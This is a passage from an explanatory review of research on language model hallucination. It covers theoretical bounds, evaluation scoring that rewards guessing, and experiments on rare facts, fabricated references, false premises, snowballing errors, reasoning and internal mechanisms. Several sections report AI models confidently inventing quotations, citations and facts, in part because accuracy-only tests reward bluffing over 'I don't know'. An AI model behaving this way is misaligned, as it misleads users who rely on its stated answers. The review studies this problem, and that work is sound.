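Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if it varies between questions), and the term with N allows for chance variation in the sample. The next table uses birthdays as the example, with sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0.

| Number of examples, N | 2/364 | Allowance for luck | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|
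| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | below 0 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound approaches 20% when the number of training examples is enormous. For a narrower class of facts, with perhaps a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is less than half that.

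The same theorem's upper bound shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. With 100 million examples, an efficient procedure that memorises every date in the training data and picks a random date for everybody else reaches an error rate of about 0.20. For each question, it also writes "I don't know" exactly as often as real text does. Adding such admissions to the training text would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model imitates how often writers admit ignorance, which depends on what the writers knew rather than on what the model learned.

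Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without prompts or abstention. In their simplest case, again with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300·(facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the share of n training documents whose fact appears exactly once. One example is a sentence in which Alexa Wilkins eats a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. If half of all such posts state facts that appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts of this kind that it writes. The third term is negligible for these posts because the possible combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which would cancel any realistic monofact rate. The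 2025 theorem replaces it with 2/364, which is small enough for the birthday example to work.

### Quotations and news stories

The theory fits the exact wording of a quotation even better than it fits a birthday. The theorem assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, and a quotation is a single string of words. There are also far more wrong wordings than wrong dates. If a 20-word statement had two plausible choices at each word, it would have about a million possible wordings, and 2/|E| would fall to about 0.000002. When one newspaper prints a councillor's remark and nobody repeats it, a calibrated base model is likely to get the words wrong. GPT-2 did reproduce John Adams's sentence about the Constitution exactly, but that line is famous.

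Officials use stock phrases, and Tom Hicks's promise to make safety the highest priority resembles many real statements. A model that learns these phrases invents more convincing quotations, but it is hardly more likely to match what somebody actually said.

Other assumptions fit news badly. The theory treats training examples as independent draws from a world that does not change. But hundreds of sites may reprint one wire report, and developers often remove duplicates, which can turn a widely printed fact into a singleton. Facts also go out of date, and GPT-2 gave an outdated age for Miley Cyrus.

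A news story also makes many claims, while the theorem assumes one answer per question. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. By that standard, a story with 12 details, each with an 18% chance of being wrong, would contain an error 91% of the time. This calculation treats the details as independent, which they are not, since GPT-2 kept repeating the name Hicks once it had written it.

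The theorem fits the Cincinnati story worst, because it assumes that every prompt comes from the same distribution as the training text and has a true answer. There was no theft, so a prompt about it has no true answer. Kalai and Vempala mention this problem with a prompt about the "15 Elves of San Salami", which nobody can complete factually. Rick Perry's appointment as Energy Secretary was also national news, so his name was not a one-off fact. The singleton rate for such a fact is close to zero, and the bound therefore gives no reason to expect an error.

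The more general point about training applies to the Cincinnati story. News reports name officials and quote them, so a model that imitates news reports will do the same, whether or not its training text supplied the right name and words.

### Errors about well-known facts

Invented references are harder for the singleton explanation to account for. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the theory published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a book or article usually appears on many pages, because authors advertise their work. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented them. They suggest that a poor model could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

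The main inequality covers this cause too. If the best classifier that a type of model can provide makes many mistakes on Is-It-Valid, every model of that type will generate many errors. One example is the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". Its error rate across the two prompts is therefore at least one half, however much text it is trained on.

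The inequality holds for every model, so no experiment could refute it. It organises the causes of error, and any reason for misclassification can be counted in err_iiv. The singleton explanation is testable and more useful, because it predicts which facts a model will get wrong.

### Why fabrication survives post-training

Post-training could solve much of the problem by teaching a model to abstain when its best answer is unlikely to be right, but it has not fully done so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

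"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores none. Even guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. On these tests, guessing is therefore the better choice however uncertain the model is. Web search does not change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

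Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores below follow from its percentages.

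| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −0.562 | −0.048 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

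This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that the scores explain why assistants still fabricate. For that explanation to hold, developers would also have to pick models largely by such scores. Developers do publish the scores prominently, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of these questions.

### A penalty that makes abstention pay

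The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) An assistant asked who said a certain sentence might have a 60% chance of being right with "Thomas Jefferson". The expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

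Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that several school and university entrance exams have used. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the main tests instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. The 2026 paper calls this an open rubric. When there is no penalty, an open rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Much of its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had come from abstaining.

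In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring but raised every score under an open rubric with a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With the consistency check | Open rubric, 1-point penalty | With the consistency check |
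|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject a method that reduced errors. But when each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty made them abstain more often, but not nearly enough. The experiment included no training under the new scoring, so it does not show how much fabrication changing the tests would remove. Ordinary users also rarely tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be for them.

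### Abstention and the cost of playing safe

Kalai and Vempala expressly reject the idea that hallucination is unavoidable, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests it. Kalai and colleagues also call this a common misconception, because a model can abstain. Their example is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else. It is of little use for questions outside the list, but it never hallucinates. The bound does not prevent this, because the program's output looks nothing like real text and its δ is therefore large.

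A separate line of theory studies this problem without probabilities. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine an opponent who secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known collection. The opponent reveals valid strings (those in the language) one at a time and never shows an invalid one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid, even if it never learns which language the opponent picked.

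The algorithm does this by leaving out anything that might be invalid. Suppose the secret set is all the multiples of some number, and the examples so far are 8 and 12. Multiples of 4 must be valid. The number 6 may be valid too, but a generator that must avoid errors has to leave it out. In this easy case, later examples will eventually settle the matter. In harder collections they never do, and the algorithm may keep generating from only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this a tension between validity and breadth.

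In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that a large class of generators cannot achieve both validity and full breadth when the examples do not eventually identify the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concludes that this tension is inherent under every formal definition of breadth proposed by then. But those definitions are demanding, and *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that an algorithm can stay valid and still cover a positive fraction of the language.

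Another option is to tolerate some errors forever. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), permitting a higher error rate makes it possible to generate more collections, although some remain impossible at any rate. The central question of *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) was still how much breadth a valid generator must give up. None of these results gives an error rate for an actual chatbot, because they concern what happens after unlimited examples. They do support the view that a model that wrote only safe statements would have to leave out many true ones.

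### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between facts that appear only once in training data and false claims by the model. They took film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more than others to control the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. A model hallucinated if it produced a combination not in the full set of true records.

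As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is lower than the monofact rate, but consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to whether the hallucination rate will rise or fall, not as a formula for predicting it.

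The rise has another possible cause. If every record appears at least twice, 10,000 examples contain at most 5,000 different records, so a bigram model has fewer names and titles to mix up. Miao and Kearns avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping the monofact rate fixed. They gave extra weight to a small subset of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples and so less calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. This is better evidence for the theory, because calibration changed while the monofact rate did not. It also suggests that removing every duplicate from training data may be a mistake.

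Miao and Kearns found the same link between monofacts and hallucination in larger neural models that they trained further on short biographies. Their study is the main test of the theory, and Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal *PNAS*.

### When the model has the fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a rival explanation for some errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because so much text connects him with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged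 from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases the model had answered correctly when asked only about the deciding fact.

Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for those errors. Hu and colleagues propose that a common association can outweigh the detail that should decide the answer, and prove that this happens under certain assumptions. One is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two candidate answers. This assumption comes close to assuming the result, and they accept that it will not always hold. Their questions forced a choice between two names, so they tested whether models choose the wrong name, not whether they invent new details.

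The two theories are compatible, because the singleton rate sets a minimum for errors and other causes can add more. Hu and colleagues' account fits the misattributed Adams quotation better, since Jefferson's name may have been the stronger association in an essay about the founders.

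## Experiments on when models invent details

If Kalai and colleagues are right about facts that appear only once in the training data, models should also make fewer errors about facts that appear more often. Researchers have tested this by comparing rare facts with common ones. They have also varied the question's premise, the sampling method, the text the model has already written, the model's size and how much it reasons before answering.

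### Rare facts and common ones

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues studied models whose training text is public. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

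To check whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions, which removed about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the document counts, because the researchers changed the training text themselves.

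Larger models did not seem to solve the problem. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, wrote 14,000 questions and ranked their subjects by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly and a version of GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

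More recent models store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

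Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact but all four to count as knowing it. But the same definitions applied to popular and rare facts, so they do not explain the difference between the two. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it passed all four tests on 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A model can therefore invent an answer even when its parameters contain the right one.

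Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They used each paper's citation count to estimate how common it was in the training data. Each answer's error rate was the share of distinct names across the real and generated lists that appeared on only one list.

| Citations | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
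|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |
| More than 4,096 | 36.4% | 36.2% | 16.9% |

The prompt required a list of names and gave no way to decline, so these rates overstate how often an assistant would volunteer false authors. They are still useful for comparing rare papers with famous ones. The models also tended to list too many authors for papers with few. For a paper with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, 2.3 of them false.

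GPT-4o did much better when it could choose the right author list from four options. Even for papers with 0–2 citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. I think the result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a model can match a title to people who work on the subject without having stored the paper. Accuracy did fall when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed well above chance.

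Citation counts are only a stand-in for training frequency. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, controlled the frequency directly by inventing 50 pairs of people and training three existing models further on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared certain facts, but the training text repeated one shared fact more often for one of them. When a question mentioned that fact, the models favoured the person who had appeared with it more often, and this preference grew as the repetition became more uneven. The preference score rose from 0.013 to 0.564 for Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 for Llama-3.2. The experiment measured preferences between two names rather than false statements, but it shows that frequency alone can bias a model towards a wrong answer.

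General fame poorly predicts which wrong answer a model will choose. In the test by Hu and colleagues, where models chose between two similar scientists, every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for instance, was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% otherwise. A link between a particular person and a particular award, field or institution seems to be what misleads the model. The wording of the question may matter too, since *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that prompts made of more common word sequences produce fewer hallucinations on average.

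### Fabricated references

Most of these experiments asked narrow questions with a known answer. A model writing a literature review has more freedom because it can choose which publications to cite. Linardon (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six reviews with at least 20 references each. For each of three mental disorders, ranging from well known to less studied, Linardon requested one general review and one review of digital treatments. Linardon then searched for every reference in several databases and counted a reference as fabricated if no real publication closely matched its title and authors.

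| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Total fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had an error such as a wrong year, volume or DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted these references.

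Depression, the most studied disorder, had by far the fewest fabrications, as the rarity explanation predicts. But each cell of the table comes from a single review, and the statistical tests treated references in the same review as independent, so one bad review could account for much of the difference between two cells. The effect of a narrower topic is particularly uncertain, because narrowing the topic raised the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder and lowered it for body dysmorphic disorder.

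### Questions about things that do not exist

Some of GPT-2's prompts described events that had never happened, such as the theft in Cincinnati. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how newer models respond to a false premise. They split real terms and names into parts and recombined them, producing inventions such as "Battle for Wagner", "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text, which left 62,411. A model passed if it abstained and failed if it answered as though the invention were real.

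Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full benchmark. Those six treated nonexistent things as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The next table gives failure rates for some of the 21 models on smaller samples.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Named event, work or place: does it exist? | Named event, work or place: what is it? |
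|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 3.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

GPT-OSS could usually say that an invented term did not exist, yet when asked what such a term meant, it gave a meaning 41% of the time. These errors therefore do not come only from failing to recognise invented terms. Asking what a term means assumes that the term exists, and the model often accepts that assumption.

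A false premise does not always have this effect. Questions about when a term originated also assume that it exists, but Llama 3.1 8B failed on only 0.9% of them, far less often than when asked directly whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning are harder because many answers would sound plausible.

The Cincinnati prompt resembles the harder questions because it presented the theft as a fact and left GPT-2 to fill in the circumstances. But GPT-2 was a base model continuing a news story, while the PhantomBench models are assistants answering a question. The results are evidence that false premises still cause fabrication after post-training, but they don't measure how a newer model would continue GPT-2's prompts.

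PhantomBench also contains few if any invented people. Jung and Gonen removed people from one of their sources, and the other sources supplied terms and events. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and the six tested on the full benchmark are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

The failure rates have errors in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models also abstained relatively often on real, common subjects, so some low rates reflect general caution. Abstentions can also contain fabrications. In a hand check of 64 abstentions, 17.2% included a false claim about something related.

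A model's behaviour on invented names may also help predict its behaviour on rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, a model's abstention rate on non-existent things correlated at 0.755 with its rate on rare things, but at only 0.322 with its rate on common ones. Models may have difficulty distinguishing a name that occurs a few times in the training data from one that never occurs.

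### Why removing randomness is not enough

Nucleus sampling and temperature are two common settings besides the top-k sampling that OpenAI used for GPT-2's samples. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, so it keeps few tokens when a few hold most of the probability and many when the probability is spread out. Temperature changes the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1. In the made-up example where the next token could be Smith (40%), Wilson (24%), Miller (20%) or Hicks (16%), this would raise Smith to 56% and lower Hicks to 9%. At a temperature of 0, the program always chooses Smith.

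Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), after finding that methods which search for the most likely text produce bland and repetitive writing. The randomness of nucleus sampling makes the text read better, but in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), Lee and colleagues found that it produced more factual errors than always taking the most likely token. They proposed reducing the randomness as each sentence goes on, since a name or date near the end usually can't vary as freely as the opening words.

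Less randomness helps only when the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 30% and a wrong one 35%. Sampling from these probabilities produces the right date 30% of the time, but at a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most likely date, which is wrong. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would always be right. For an obscure person, the model may spread its probability over many dates, and the most likely one will usually be wrong.

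Experiments show that language models make factual errors even without random sampling. Kandpal and colleagues had BLOOM always choose the most likely token, so its wrong answers about rare facts involved no random choice. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about small simulated worlds in which a program could determine every correct answer. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o answered 12.6% of the questions about grid-shaped worlds wrongly. This result extends the finding to a newer model, though the questions were about objects on a grid rather than real people.

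### How one false detail leads to others

After GPT-2 invented Tom Hicks, it kept quoting him. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether an early error makes a model state things that it would otherwise reject. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before explaining.

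Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale. When they asked in a new conversation whether Hale had studied there, GPT-4 answered no, he had gone to Bowdoin. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had given to support its answers when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

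The models had apparently invented these claims to fit an answer they had already given. But the percentages may overstate how often this happened, because every claim tested was false. "No" was always the right reply, so a model that tended to say no would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The Hale example is more convincing because GPT-4 also supplied the correct college.

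Error rates were similarly high at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues did not test top-k or nucleus sampling, but argued that neither would help, because both discard unlikely tokens and so make an immediate "Yes" or "No" even more likely. Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and reduced those about prime numbers to 10% or less. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, because a mistake in an early step led to others.

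Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in open models' long factual answers rather than in yes-or-no questions, checking each claim against sources. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The ratio between the two risks rose from 1.08 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion.

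The paper's figures show that larger models are not less reliable, although its title suggests they are. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74% to 29% between those two models. The chance after an unsupported claim, found by multiplying by the ratios, fell from about 80% to about 50%. Unsupported claims became more common towards the end of an answer. The table uses Chakrabarti's estimates for one set of prompts, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

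| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate rises the most in relative terms because it starts so low. That model is still the most accurate of the three at the end of its answers. An accurate opening paragraph is weak evidence that the details further down are correct.

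When a model makes two false claims in a row, the first may have caused the second, or both may concern an obscure part of the subject. To help separate these explanations, Chakrabarti intervened during generation. A stronger model scored the candidate tokens, and the program reduced the probability of those on which the two models' disagreement was unusually far from its average. Using this method only between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21–60% of the second errors. This suggests that a model can still recover after its first mistake. Whether the first mistake caused the second is less clear, because the stronger model may have contributed its own knowledge, although the method kept the average disagreement fixed to limit this.

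### What larger models and reasoning change

Size mainly affects how many facts a model stores. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to store 23%. As the models got larger, a growing share of their errors involved facts they had stored but could not recall.

A larger model in the same family does not always fabricate less about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen asked models where non-existent events and similar things were located. Qwen3 answered as if they existed 16.1% of the time with 14 billion parameters and 43.1% of the time with 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from 3.7% with 8 billion parameters to 36.2% with 70 billion. These models may differ in post-training as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

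Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which helps them recall even simple facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to do this, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had stored but could not otherwise recall, with the largest gains for rare facts. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts the models had not stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that have no steps to work through. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Facts in the reasoning also helped. When the model was given a list of related facts from its reasoning, without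 any that gave away the answer, it recalled more answers than with meaningless text of similar length.

The model generates those facts itself, so they can be false, and errors can then accumulate in the reasoning as well as in the answer. When every fact that Gekhman and colleagues could check in the reasoning was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, which would exaggerate the difference. However, a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, so difficulty does not explain all of it.

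Whether more reasoning helps also depends on the model. Hu and colleagues ran their scientist test at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% |

Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because Hu and colleagues used a Gemini model to write the questions. Supplying both scientists' profiles in the prompt reduced errors more than extra reasoning did. The error rate fell to zero in six of the eight configurations and to at most 3.38% in the other two, which suggests that the models could compare the two people well enough once the prompt included the facts.

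In Liu and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's overall error rate from 5.9% to 6.4%. It reduced mistakes about what was visible but increased mistakes about what would happen next. On PhantomBench, reasoning models did well when asked whether a term existed but badly when asked about its details. GPT-OSS made up explanations for 54.8% of non-existent terms at its low reasoning setting and still did so for 41.0% at medium.

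## What happens inside a model when it recalls or invents a fact

Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store a fact in its parameters and still answer wrongly. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone where recall failed, so some examine the numbers the model computes while producing it. They can also change those numbers partway through and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

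GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that passes every token through a series of layers. The full model has 48 layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of 1,600 numbers, and every layer updates it by adding two terms:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token's state at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

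Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a property in a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that the Texas activity helped produce the original answer.

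Interventions can mislead too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an edit may create hidden states outside the model's normal range, and that removing one part of a model may change little if other parts do the same job.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL, the full-size model that wrote the Cincinnati story. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt under three conditions:

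1. In the clean run, they saved every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. This removed information about the subject and lowered the probability of "Seattle".
3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

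The probability regained in the restoration run measures how much that one state contributes to recalling the fact. Repeating the run for every token and layer shows where restoring a state helps.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding.

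The position is informative because a token cannot draw on later ones. At the end of "Space Needle", GPT-2 has no access to "is in downtown", so the state there must hold information about the building without any cue that its location is needed. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

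They tested the idea by editing the parameters of one middle-layer MLP to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time after editing, up from 22.2% before. This looked like good evidence that tracing had found where GPT-2 stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that tracing where a model stores a fact did little to predict where editing it would succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a similar model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several different layers. Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range the editing method normally used, yet the edits still worked. At every layer they tried except the last, editing achieved more than 96% of the largest possible change on average. The choice of layer explained 94.7%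 of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

The tracing result still holds despite this criticism, since restoring the state at the end of a name does bring back much of the right answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. But tracing identifies a state that information passes through, and the parameters that put it there may be spread over many layers. A successful edit doesn't identify those parameters either, because changing one layer can override a fact that the layer never stored.

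### Features for known and unknown names

Tracing starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly, so it shows little about what happens when there is no fact to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in *Do I Know This Entity?* by asking Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

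They then looked for differences in the hidden state at the last token of the name, the position that Meng and colleagues had found important. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, and its activation a measures how strongly that feature is present. The term b is a constant. Most activations are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to.

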